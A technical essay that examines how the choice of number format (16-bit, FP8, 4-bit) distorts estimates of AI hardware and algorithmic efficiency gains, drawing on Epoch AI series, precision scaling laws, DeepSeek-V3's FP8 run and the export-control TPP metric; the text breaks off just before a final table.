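The choice of number format changes this result by a factor of two. The hardware gain of 11 compares a Google TPU v3 device, at 420 trillion operations per second and $8 an hour, with an H100, at 1,979 trillion and $3.44 an hour. The TPU figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, but the H100 figure is the peak for FP8, or for BF16 with the doubling from sparsity. With the ordinary BF16 peak of 989 trillion, the hardware gain falls to 5.5 and the remainder rises to 4.5. If the 2024 run used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the factor of 11 includes a hardware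 speed-up that the run did not get.

Yet utilisation alone probably doesn't explain a 4.5-fold gain, which would require the 2019 run to have used less than 22% of its chips' peak. Errors in the other inputs could easily explain the difference. The author warns that the prices and the assumed length of GPT-2's training could be off by a factor of four.

### The price of a fixed test score

*The Price of Progress* measures efficiency in money, for running trained models rather than training them. To get the cost of running a model on a benchmark, it multiplies archived token prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI services, by the number of tokens the model used, as recorded by Epoch AI. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the data include 138 prices for 93 models between April 2024 and November 2025.

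A regression then estimates how fast the cost of a given score falls. The main results use only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. Among open-weight models, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. The study removes from this figure the hardware trend reported in *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year* (2024), an analysis by Robi Rahman of Epoch AI.

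That hardware series covers leading data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server, including networking and other equipment, by eight and adjusts it for inflation. The series appears to use a fixed number format, because its growth rate is close to the fixed-format trends of 31% to 39% a year found elsewhere. A series that switched to FP8 with the H100 would probably have grown much faster.

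The study seems to make a small mistake when it applies this rate. Its tables multiply the annual price decline by 0.7, as if the cost of a fixed amount of computing fell 30% a year. But if performance per dollar improves by 30%, the cost falls by only 23%, because 1/1.3 is 0.77. The correct adjustment is to divide by 1.3, which gives slightly faster algorithmic progress:

| Open-weight models | Annual fall in cost | Published remainder | Remainder after dividing by 1.3 |
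|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, best value | 4.60× | 3.22× | 3.54× |
| GPQA Diamond, all | 1.21× | 0.85× | 0.93× |
| AIME (mathematics), best value | 4.68× | 3.28× | 3.60× |
| AIME (mathematics), all | 2.66× | 1.86× | 2.05× |

The choice of models affects the result far more than this correction does. With all open-weight models included, the remainder for GPQA Diamond falls below 1, which would mean that algorithms got slightly worse. The study argues that the best-value models are more relevant because a sensible customer would choose them. That is reasonable, but the figure of about 3× a year then describes those models and not open-weight models in general.

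Savings from quantisation, which here means running a trained model in a shorter number format, end up in the remainder. If a hosting company switches a model from 16 to 8 bits, each chip can serve more customers and the company can lower its price. A fixed-format hardware series does not include that saving, so the regression counts it as algorithmic progress. The study defines algorithmic progress more narrowly, as a reduction in the operations needed for a task.

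The data may make this effect stronger. The study uses the price of the cheapest provider, and cheap providers have a strong reason to use low-precision formats. The test scores come from Epoch AI, whose evaluations may have used a different provider. If Epoch AI tested a 16-bit version of a model and the cheapest provider sold an 8-bit version, the data would combine the 8-bit price with the 16-bit score and miss any loss of accuracy.

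The size of the effect is unknown. If the cheapest providers all moved from 16 to 8 bits during the 19 months of the study, and this halved their costs, the switch would contribute a factor of about 1.55 a year to the trend. Removing it would lower the published 3.2× a year to about 2.1×. If they had already moved to 8 bits before April 2024, the switch would contribute nothing. Both 3.2× and 2.1× are well inside the study's 90% confidence interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

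The study compares its 3× estimate to a measured 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant. That gain appears to be the total from 2023 to 2025, which is only about 1.8× a year, so the comparison supports the 3× figure less than it seems to.

Whether a price-based estimate should include quantisation depends on its purpose. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research without more chips or more human researchers. It measures efficiency as the research that AI systems produce per unit of compute. A developer with a fixed number of chips gets more research by running its automated researchers in a shorter number format, so a measure that includes quantisation suits this question better than an operation count.

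However, the model also assumes that efficiency gains can continue, whereas gains from shorter formats run out after a few halvings. This matters because the central estimate of returns to efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency, so a 7% lower logarithmic growth rate would reduce it to 1. Temporary gains from quantisation could easily account for 7% of a price-based estimate of that rate, although the 95% interval for returns, 0.45 to 2.52, is far wider than any correction for precision.

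### Algorithm or hardware

Researchers disagree about whether to count lower precision as hardware progress or algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, treats it as algorithmic. He catalogues 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models. His "Efficiencies" category covers techniques that reduce the operations, memory or time needed for each training step, and he gives low precision as an example.

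Barnett's catalogue therefore includes the speed-up from low precision, which the rate he quotes beside it leaves out. For that rate he cites Ho and colleagues, who estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. His hardware measure avoids counting the gain twice. He equates 5,000 trillion operations per second with 5 H100s or 16 A100s, which matches the chips' 16-bit peaks. At the H100's FP8 peak, the same figure would equal about two and a half H100s.

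Lower precision can reasonably be called algorithmic progress, partly because researchers had to invent methods such as loss scaling, find out which parts of a network tolerate coarse rounding, and test these methods by training models. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations needed almost no such testing because they compute the same result more efficiently. Lower precision changes the result slightly, so in this respect it is more like a new training method than a faster library. It can also speed up chips that a developer already owns.

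Low-precision training methods, however, speed up arithmetic only on chips with circuits for those formats. The A100 has no FP8 circuits, so a developer who works out how to train in FP8 gets no arithmetic speedup on it. Chip makers also have to set aside space for these circuits years before developers know how well the formats will work. Epoch AI treats lower precision as part of hardware performance.

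Researchers in other fields have separated hardware from software by swapping them. Ho and colleagues describe a study of programs that solve logic problems, in which modern programs on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as old programs on computers from 2019. The same test for lower precision, using peak speeds relative to an A100 in 16 bits, gives this:

| | Training program in 16 bits | Training program in FP8 |
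|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1 | 1 (no FP8 circuits) |
| H100 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

The new program gives no gain on the old chip, and the new chip gives a factor of 3.2 with the old program. The remaining factor of 2 appears only when the developer has both, and it seems to come from whichever one the developer adopts second.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* uses Shapley values for a similar problem. This method from game theory averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Applied here on a logarithmic scale, it splits the factor of 2 equally between hardware and algorithms, with √2, or about 1.4, going to each. Hardware's share is then 3.2 × √2 ≈ 4.5 and the algorithms' share is about 1.4, which multiply to the correct total of 6.4.

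Splitting the factor of 2 equally between the hardware and algorithmic trends is no more correct than assigning all of it to one. Any of these choices works for a forecast if it is applied consistently to both trends. Counting the full factor in both gives a product of 12.8 instead of 6.4.

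## What training in 8 and 4 bits saves in practice

Training in 8 or 4 bits saves much less than the peak throughputs of chips suggest. In a test by NVIDIA, training ran 1.33 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and 1.59 times as fast in a 4-bit format, although peak throughput is 2 and 4 times as high. Coarser rounding offsets part of that gain, so the earlier example, with *u* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.95, overstated the savings.

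### Measured speed

NVIDIA trained Llama 3 8B, Meta's open-weight 8-billion-parameter model, in four formats. Two of them, MXFP8 and NVFP4, attach scale factors to small blocks of numbers so that one large value does not make its neighbours round to zero. MXFP8 has one factor for every 32 values, while NVFP4 has one for every 16 and another for the whole array. The table compares the measured speeds with NVIDIA's specified peaks for its B200 chip, in trillions of operations per second.

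| Format | Measured speed | Speed-up over BF16 | B200 peak | Utilisation | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | 1 | 2,250 | 52% | 1 |
| FP8 | 1,547 | 1.33 | 4,500 | 34% | 0.66 |
| MXFP8 | 1,540 | 1.32 | 4,500 | 34% | 0.66 |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 1.59 | 9,000 | 21% | 0.40 |

The GB200, a faster-running version of the same chip, has peaks of about 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000. Using these peaks would lower every utilisation figure by a tenth but leave *u* unchanged, since *u* is the speed-up divided by *r*.

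The earlier model of a training step, in which only the matrix multiplications become faster, fits both speed-ups. If they take up a share *x* of the BF16 step and become *r* times as fast, the whole step speeds up by

1 / (1 − *x* + *x*/*r*)

With *x* = 0.494, this gives 1.33 for *r* = 2 and 1.59 for *r* = 4. The close match is partly luck, because the NVFP4 run kept its last four layers in BF16 and processed four sequences at a time instead of two. If only about half of the step benefits, even infinitely fast low-precision arithmetic could not quite double the training speed. On NVIDIA's Rubin chip, where the 4-bit peak is 8.75 times the BF16 peak, the same *x* would give a speed-up of 1.78.

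Some of the remaining time goes to work that 4-bit training creates. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), which covers 4-bit training on Huawei's AI chips, lists the extra high-precision calculations that different methods need to keep training stable. It warns that these calculations can become a bottleneck in large runs and reduce the effective speed-up.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in these results, because fast low-precision arithmetic is a main reason to buy its newer chips. Other developers may well gain less. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a 4-billion-parameter language model, gives an end-to-end speed-up of about 20% for NVFP4 over BF16, using NVIDIA's software. If peak throughput again rose 4-fold, *u* was only 0.3. The developers switched back to BF16 for roughly the last quarter of the 6 trillion training tokens. If BF16 ran at the same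 speed throughout, the whole run was about 14% faster than it would have been without NVFP4.

### A formula for the loss of quality

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training in fewer bits has the same effect on loss as shrinking the model. They started from the usual formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens and replaced *N* with a smaller, effective number of parameters:

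*L* = *A* / *N*ₑ^α + *B* / *D*^β + *E*

*N*ₑ = *N* × (1 − e^(−*P*/γ₁)) × (1 − e^(−*P*/γ₂)) × (1 − e^(−*P*/γ₃))

Here *P* is the number of bits. The three factors describe the damage from rounding the weights (the model's parameters), the activations (the intermediate results it passes between layers) and the attention cache (what it has computed about earlier words). The constants γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ measure how sensitive each is to rounding. As *P* grows, each factor approaches 1 and the penalty disappears.

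The fitted version also adds an offset to each exponent, which the formula above omits for simplicity. The values of γ are 2.67, 2.21 and 0.96, and the offsets are 0.30, 1.41 and 2.42. In 8 bits, the weights factor is 1 − e^(0.30 − 8/2.67), or about 0.93. The other two factors are 0.89 and 0.997, and the product of all three is 0.83. An 8-bit model therefore performs like a 16-bit model with about 17% fewer parameters. In 4 bits, the factors are 0.70, 0.33 and 0.83, and their product is 0.19. Without the offsets, the 4-bit product would be 0.64.

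For the cost of training, Kumar and colleagues assume that time is proportional to the number of bits. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so the cost in 16-bit equivalents is

*C* = 6*ND* × *P*/16

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens in 16 bits and wants the same loss in fewer bits. Keeping the text fixed and enlarging the model until *N*ₑ is the same as before gives these figures:

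| Bits | *N*ₑ/*N* | Parameters needed | Operations | Cost relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.0 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.2 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 5.2 billion | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.30 |

Moving from 16 to 8 bits halves the cost of each operation but takes 20% more operations, so *q* is 0.83 and the run is cheaper by a factor of 1.67. Moving to 4 bits halves the cost per operation again but takes more than four times as many operations as the 16-bit run, so the 4-bit run costs more than the 16-bit one.

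The same arithmetic gives the best number of bits. On a fixed budget, the product of *N*ₑ and *D* is proportional to (*N*ₑ/*N*)/*P*, and a larger product lets a developer reach a lower loss. The ratio is 0.062 for 16 bits, 0.103 for 8, 0.106 for 7 and 0.048 for 4. Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so the optimum is the same for small and large runs, provided the developer can choose the size of the model.

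These results depend on the assumption that halving the bits doubles the speed. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the real gain is usually smaller. With NVIDIA's measured speed-ups, the 8-bit run in the table would cost 0.90 times as much as the 16-bit run (1.20/1.33), and the 4-bit run would cost 3.3 times as much.

The evidence comes from 465 small training runs, with models of 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. Kumar and colleagues simulated the rounding on H100s without using fast low-precision circuits. They rounded numbers to integers, and only in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions. The backward pass, which computes the changes to the weights, stayed in high precision even though it accounts for about two thirds of the operations. They then trained larger models, up to about 1.6 billion parameters, in floating-point formats and again found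 the best results near 7 to 8 bits. The integer formula no longer fit well at 4 bits, where the floating-point models did better than it predicted.

### Floating-point formats fit the formula poorly

*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), by researchers at Tencent and several universities, tested the formula on floating-point training and found large errors, especially in the shortest formats. Counting only the total number of bits ignores how a format divides them between exponent and mantissa. The Tencent group fitted a new formula to 358 runs, with models of 41 to 679 million parameters and up to 100 billion tokens. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

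penalty = (*D*^β / *N*^α) × log₂ *b* / (γ (*e* + 0.5)^δ (*m* + 0.5)^ν)

Here *e* and *m* are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, and *b* is the block size, the number of values that share a scale factor. The penalty shrinks with more bits or smaller blocks and grows with the amount of text per parameter. Under this formula, the best precision rises slowly with the budget but stays between 4 and 8 bits from 10²¹ to 10³¹ operations.

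This range is probably too optimistic about short formats. The Tencent group rounded only one of the two inputs to each matrix multiplication, after finding that rounding the other did more harm. Kumar and colleagues point out that current chips run faster only when both inputs are in the short format. The fitted penalty therefore describes a milder kind of low-precision training than the kind that saves time.

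The formula also implies that beyond a certain point, training a low-precision model on more text makes it worse. For a model with 1 billion parameters, that point is 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4. Later 4-bit runs used more text per parameter than this without obvious trouble. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, with loss and test scores close to those of an FP8 version. That is about 830 tokens per parameter, twice the ratio at the turning point predicted for the 1-billion-parameter model in FP4. The comparison is loose, because larger models and smaller blocks both raise the turning point.

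### What 4-bit training needs

Newer methods have made 4-bit training far less harmful than the 2024 formula implies. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained a 430-million-parameter model on 12.8 billion tokens with several NVFP4 recipes. The best recipe raised the loss by 1.07% over BF16, and the one from NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run raised it by 1.41%. With Kumar and colleagues' fitted constants, the formula predicts an increase of about 9% for a 4-bit model of that size.

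Part of the improvement comes from block scale factors. Another method, stochastic rounding, rounds each number up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. A third method mixes the values in a block before rounding to spread out extreme values. Kim and colleagues found that rounding only the backward pass raised the loss by 0.32% to 0.72%, compared with 0.94% to 1.22% for rounding only the forward pass.

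Kim and colleagues also argue that some of the damage remains however large the model or dataset is. They illustrate this with a single weight whose ideal value is 0.25 but which must round to 0 or 1. Rounding to 0 gives the lower loss, but training updates an unrounded copy of the weight, which repeatedly drifts up until it rounds to 1 and is then pushed back. The model therefore uses the wrong value every fourth step, however long it trains.

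They added a permanent error of this kind to their formula, which then predicted the loss of larger models more accurately than the best earlier one. With this error included, the best precision depends on the compute budget. The savings from 4-bit arithmetic outweigh the permanent error in a small run, but the error matters more in a large run, where the other sources of loss have shrunk. If 8-bit multiplications are 1.8 times as fast as BF16 and 4-bit ones 3 times as fast, the formula predicts that 8 bits are better than 4 in the forward pass above about 10²⁰ operations and in both passes above about 5 × 10²². Their largest run used only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, so the second threshold is a long extrapolation.

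Kim and colleagues present the rising optimum as a departure from earlier work, but the Tencent formula also has one. There is some theoretical support for the idea that low precision does more harm at larger scale. Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, analysed a simple linear model trained with stochastic rounding and averaged over the course of training. Rounding in the backward pass affected how quickly the smallest achievable error falls as compute grows, but rounding in the forward pass did not. In that case *q* would depend on the size of the run, so a forecaster could not measure it once and reuse it. It is unclear how well this result carries over to language models.

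Small experiments can also mislead. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared recipes on an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, each trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues stopped well before that point, at 35.8 billion tokens.

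Agrusa and colleagues' best recipe kept the last 15% of the network in BF16. The final loss was just under 1.2% higher than with BF16 training for the 8-billion-parameter model and just under 0.81% higher for the mixture of experts. With every layer in NVFP4, the 8-billion-parameter run failed after about 300 billion tokens. NVIDIA found the same in its Llama tests, where keeping the last four layers in BF16 was enough to prevent failure. Keeping layers in BF16 limits the speed-up. If 15% of the multiplications stay in BF16 and the rest become four times as fast, the overall speed-up for multiplications is only 2.8 times.

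Even 8-bit training can fail. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Anand and Su (2025) trained nearly a thousand small language models in block-scaled formats such as MXFP8, and every combination of formats eventually became unstable. They traced much of the problem to the weights of the normalisation layers, which keep activations within a steady range. These weights cluster so tightly around 1 that a whole block can round to the same number. But NVIDIA's MXFP8 runs stayed stable for 1 trillion tokens, probably because they used MXFP8 only in the large matrix multiplications.

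Two of Anand and Su's remedies made training stable but lost much of the speedup. Keeping activations in BF16 gives each multiplication a 16-bit input, so the chip cannot use its 8-bit circuits. Using FP8 only in the forward pass speeds up a third of the operations, which makes training at most 1.2 times as fast.

### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one of the best-documented large FP8 training runs. DeepSeek-V3, built by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is a mixture of experts that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek did most of the large matrix multiplications in FP8, with one scale factor for every 128 activations and one for every 128 × 128 block of weights. It kept the attention calculations, the normalisation layers and the layers at the start and end of the network in higher precision.

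DeepSeek found that the chip's tensor cores kept only about 14 bits when adding up FP8 products, so its program moved the partial sums to ordinary FP32 circuits after every 128 products. In trial runs of about 1 trillion tokens on two smaller models, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss.

The number of operations follows from the active parameters and the 14.8 trillion training tokens:

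6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same peak throughput but slower connections between chips. Each chip therefore averaged about 343 trillion operations per second, which is 35% of the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion and 17% of the 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion. The same run looks ordinary against the 16-bit peak and poor against the 8-bit peak. Neither percentage shows how much time FP8 saved, because that depends on how fast the same model would train in BF16.

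The choice of peak matters more when analysts have to infer operations from chip-hours. Suppose an analyst knew only DeepSeek's chip-hours and assumed 40% utilisation, a typical figure for 16-bit training. The estimate would be 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations with the 16-bit peak, about 15% too high, and 7.6 × 10²⁴ with the 8-bit peak, more than twice the true number. Utilisation is typically lower in FP8, as NVIDIA's test shows, so the 40% assumption does not suit the 8-bit peak, even though that peak seems the natural choice for an FP8 run.

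Estimating operations from a chip's 16-bit peak can undercount them. NVIDIA's NVFP4 run reached 82% of the B200's BF16 peak, so an analyst who assumed 50% would count 39% too few operations and miss much of the gain from 4-bit arithmetic. Counting operations from parameters and tokens avoids both errors.

These errors also inflate effective compute. If an analyst counts twice as many operations as DeepSeek performed and multiplies them by an estimate of algorithmic progress from other models, effective compute is overstated by a factor of two. The growth in operations then includes a doubling in speed that the run did not achieve.

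### Putting numbers on *r*, *u* and *q*

To find *q* for these runs, a gap in loss has to be converted into operations. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model provides a widely used formula:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The predicted loss for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens is 2.04, so Agrusa and colleagues' gap of 1.2% is about 0.025. Lowering the loss by that much would take about 26% more parameters and 26% more text, or 1.26² ≈ 1.59 times as many operations, which makes *q* about 0.63. For the same model, closing DeepSeek's 0.25% gap would take about 10% more operations, so *q* would be 0.91 for FP8.

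Combining these values with NVIDIA's speeds gives the following estimates for a change from BF16:

| New format | *r* | *u* | *q* | True gain | Lowest-format series × operation-based estimate | Lowest-format series × time-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The true gain from NVFP4 is about 1 because the extra operations cancel the 1.59-fold speed-up. This estimate is at the pessimistic end of a wide range because it uses the upper limit of the loss gap. It also combines different models and datasets. If the higher loss did not matter, the true gains would be 1.33 for 8-bit training and 1.59 for NVFP4.

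It may matter less than the table implies. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA switched a large NVFP4 run to BF16 at three points and compared the loss with that of the run that stayed in NVFP4. After 74 billion more tokens, the loss in BF16 was lower by 0.33% when the switch came at 5 trillion tokens, 0.34% at 10 trillion, and 0.03% at 16 trillion. This doesn't show what a run entirely in BF16 would have reached, but a gap of 0.34% would put *q* at about 0.88 for the 8-billion-parameter example, and the true gain from NVFP4 at about 1.4.

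Test scores are less informative. NVIDIA concludes that low precision preserves accuracy, and on most tests some low-precision models score above their BF16 counterparts and others below. One NVFP4 model scored 4 points above its BF16 counterpart on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, which is surely noise. But on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, all nine low-precision models scored below their BF16 counterparts, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, so low precision probably does reduce quality slightly.

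Even without double counting, a series based on each chip's lowest-precision format overstates the gain about 1.5-fold for FP8 and 2.5-fold for NVFP4, because it leaves out the fall in utilisation (*u*). Utilisation falls with each halving of the bits, so the error grows as chips add shorter formats. With a time-based estimate, the series overstates the gain for NVFP4 fourfold.

### When developers change formats

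Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) estimates how quickly developers have switched to new training formats. Epoch AI used a language model to search technical reports and code, and identified the formats used to train 272 of 837 notable AI models. FP16 and BF16 each reached half of new models in about three years and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could be the standard format by around 2028.

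The H100 introduced FP8 to NVIDIA's data-centre chips in 2022, so on this projection a lowest-format series includes the gain up to six years before FP8 becomes standard. The delay is probably shorter for the largest training runs, because Epoch AI found that early adopters tend to be near the top in compute, often at or above the 90th percentile for their year. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained in FP8, came out less than three years after NVIDIA announced the H100. Anand and Su mention reports that Meta's Llama 4 and Cohere's Command A were also trained in FP8.

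The date when 8-bit training became common is hard to determine because many developers of prominent recent models do not publish their training formats. Epoch AI's sample therefore leaves out some of the models that matter most to forecasts, though its automated labels seem reliable, with 8 errors in a hand-checked sample of 194. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues also note in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the date is unknown. So a forecaster can't simply move the FP8 gain from the year of the chip's release to the year when developers began to use it.

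Four-bit training has moved quickly from experiments to large models, at least at NVIDIA. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, that NVIDIA pre-trained in NVFP4 on a corpus of 25 trillion tokens. One pass through that corpus takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half of DeepSeek-V3's total. The model came out about two years after NVIDIA announced its first chips with FP4 circuits. But NVIDIA has unusually strong reasons to adopt its own format early, so its models are weak evidence of when other developers will follow.

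## Chip performance weighted by bit width

Total Processing Performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number it operates on. Doubling a chip's operations per second by halving the length of the numbers therefore leaves its TPP unchanged. Epoch AI used TPP to build a price-performance series in 2026. The weighting removes most of the precision gain, but roughly 9 percentage points of the series' 49% annual growth come from faster 4-bit circuits on a single chip, NVIDIA's GB300.

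### The export-control formula

TPP comes from US restrictions on selling AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US Department of Commerce, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Chip makers count this as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS, which normally gives the figure on the specification sheet. According to the National Law Review, the 2023 rule kept the performance threshold from the first controls of October 2022 and dropped a separate test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips.

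The H100's TPP is about 15,800 whether calculated from its 16-bit peak (989 × 16 = 15,824) or its 8-bit peak (1,979 × 8 = 15,832).

The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. An FP8 multiplication counts as 8 bits even if the chip adds up the results in FP32. The rule uses dense performance figures, without the doubling from sparsity. If a chip supports several formats, the highest product of performance and bit length counts.

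Regulators want to catch chips that are powerful in any format, so it makes sense for them to use the highest product. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. The A100 just exceeds it, with a TPP of 4,992 in 16, 8 or 4 bits. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the threshold. IFP, a think tank, puts the H100 at almost 10 times the thresholds, which fits the rule's lowest threshold of 1,600, for chips with high TPP for their size.

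The highest-product rule is less suitable for measuring progress. It lets the format change from one chip to the next, and adding a new format to a chip can raise its TPP but never lower it.

TPP also includes the gain from tensor cores. The H100's ordinary FP32 circuits give a TPP of 67 × 32 = 2,144, and moving to 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores multiplies this by 7.4. To remove the whole difference between old FP32 figures and new 8-bit ones, an analyst would have to divide out this factor separately.

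### Performance per dollar of the chips people bought

Epoch AI's series covers 24 chips from the first quarter of 2023 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Most of the earlier GPU series treat each model as one data point, however few units it sold. This one adds up the TPP of all the chips sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

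The result is an average of each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by its share of spending. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent $60.1 billion. The GB300 accounted for 53% of that and its predecessor, the GB200, for 26%, so these two chips largely determine the average.

Epoch AI finds that price-performance grew 49% a year after adjusting for inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Without the adjustment, it grew 45% a year.

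Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, replaced the H100. A constant annual rate of 49% therefore does not describe any part of the period well. That rate depends on how much of the Blackwell transition falls within the three years of data, much as the effect of a one-off format change on annual growth depends on the length of the series.

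Some of the early growth was not technical progress. Epoch AI combines the H100 with the H200, a version with more memory, and assumes that the price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, the line rises from 0.80 to 1.00 over the three years. The specification doesn't change, so the whole rise comes from the assumed price cut and inflation.

Prices are a weak point of the series. Epoch AI uses one price per chip, except for the H100 line, and ignores later discounts and differences between customers. The prices cover the chip or its module but not the server. Most of these chips have no list price, so Epoch AI uses news reports, executives' statements and order values to estimate what buyers paid.

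Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use. Epoch AI prices these chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the margin an outside buyer would normally pay. This makes Google's TPU v6e look 5.9 times as cost-effective as the H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times. In the second quarter of 2025, these two chips accounted for about 9% of spending but 24% of the performance bought.

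Fitting a line to Epoch AI's quarterly table of spending and performance per dollar reproduces the 49% trend. Leaving out the v6e and Trainium2 lowers it to about 40%. This correction is crude, since Google and Amazon did get those chips' performance for their money, but it suggests that the price convention has a large effect on the trend.

Epoch AI also warns that peak figures can differ substantially from real performance, which depends on software, memory and the connections between chips. The series counts chips sold, including some that were not yet running.

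### Does the GB300 include a precision gain?

Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 offered 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB300 offered 2.33 times. The GB300 therefore appears to offer 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200.

The GB200 and GB300 have the same peak tensor-core speeds in most formats. For a rack of 72 chips of either kind, NVIDIA lists peaks with sparsity of 360,000 trillion operations per second in 16 bits and 720,000 trillion in FP8. The dense rates are half as high, which works out to 2,500 trillion per chip in 16 bits and 5,000 trillion in FP8. In 4 bits, the dense peak rises from 10,000 trillion per chip on the GB200 to 15,000 trillion on the GB300. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that the 16-bit and FP8 speeds are unchanged and that the improvements are in FP4 and memory.

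Multiplying each peak by its bit length gives:

| Chip | 16-bit peak × 16 | 8-bit peak × 8 | 4-bit peak × 4 | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | No 4-bit circuits | 15,832 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

For the first three chips, the choice of format makes no difference. For the GB300, it changes the result by a factor of 1.5.

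Epoch AI does not say in its account of the series which format it used for the GB300, but its prices make the answer fairly clear. An H100 at $26,000 provides 15,832 / 26,000 = 0.609 units of TPP per dollar. The GB200 provides 1.76 times as much, or 1.07. Its TPP is 40,000, which implies a price of about $37,300. This is within the range of $33,000 to $42,000 that *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates for the GB200.

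The GB300 provides 1.42 units per dollar, 2.33 times the H100's 0.609. At that rate, a TPP of 60,000 implies a price of about $42,300, close to the middle of the estimated range of $38,000 to $49,000. A TPP of 40,000 would imply $28,200, which is well below the range and less than the older GB200 costs. Even at the bottom of the range, a TPP of 40,000 would give the GB300 only 1.73 times as many units per dollar as the H100.

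Epoch AI's statement that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 also fits a TPP of 60,000 better than one of 40,000. The P100 performs 19 trillion operations per second in FP16, so its TPP is about 304. A TPP of 60,000 is 197 times that, and 40,000 is 132 times.

So Epoch AI almost certainly used the 4-bit peak. Using the 16-bit peak instead lowers the GB300 from 2.33 to 2.33 × 40,000 / 60,000 = 1.55, and the ranking of the two chips reverses:

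| Measure | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 relative to GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied price | $37,300 | $42,300 | 1.13 |
| TPP per dollar, relative to the H100 | 1.76 | 2.33 | 1.32 |
| 16-bit operations per dollar, relative to the H100 | 1.76 | 1.55 | 0.88 |

A developer who trains in 16 or 8 bits pays about 13% more for a GB300 and gets no more peak operations per second. But the GB300 also has about 100 GB more memory, which You and colleagues estimate could add roughly $6,000 to the price. That would explain the whole price difference even if buyers placed no value on the 4-bit circuits. Neither TPP nor a count of 16-bit operations includes memory.

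The effect on the whole series is substantial because the GB300 sold so well. Recalculating the quarterly averages with the GB300 at its 16-bit peak gives these figures, again relative to an H100 at its 2025 price:

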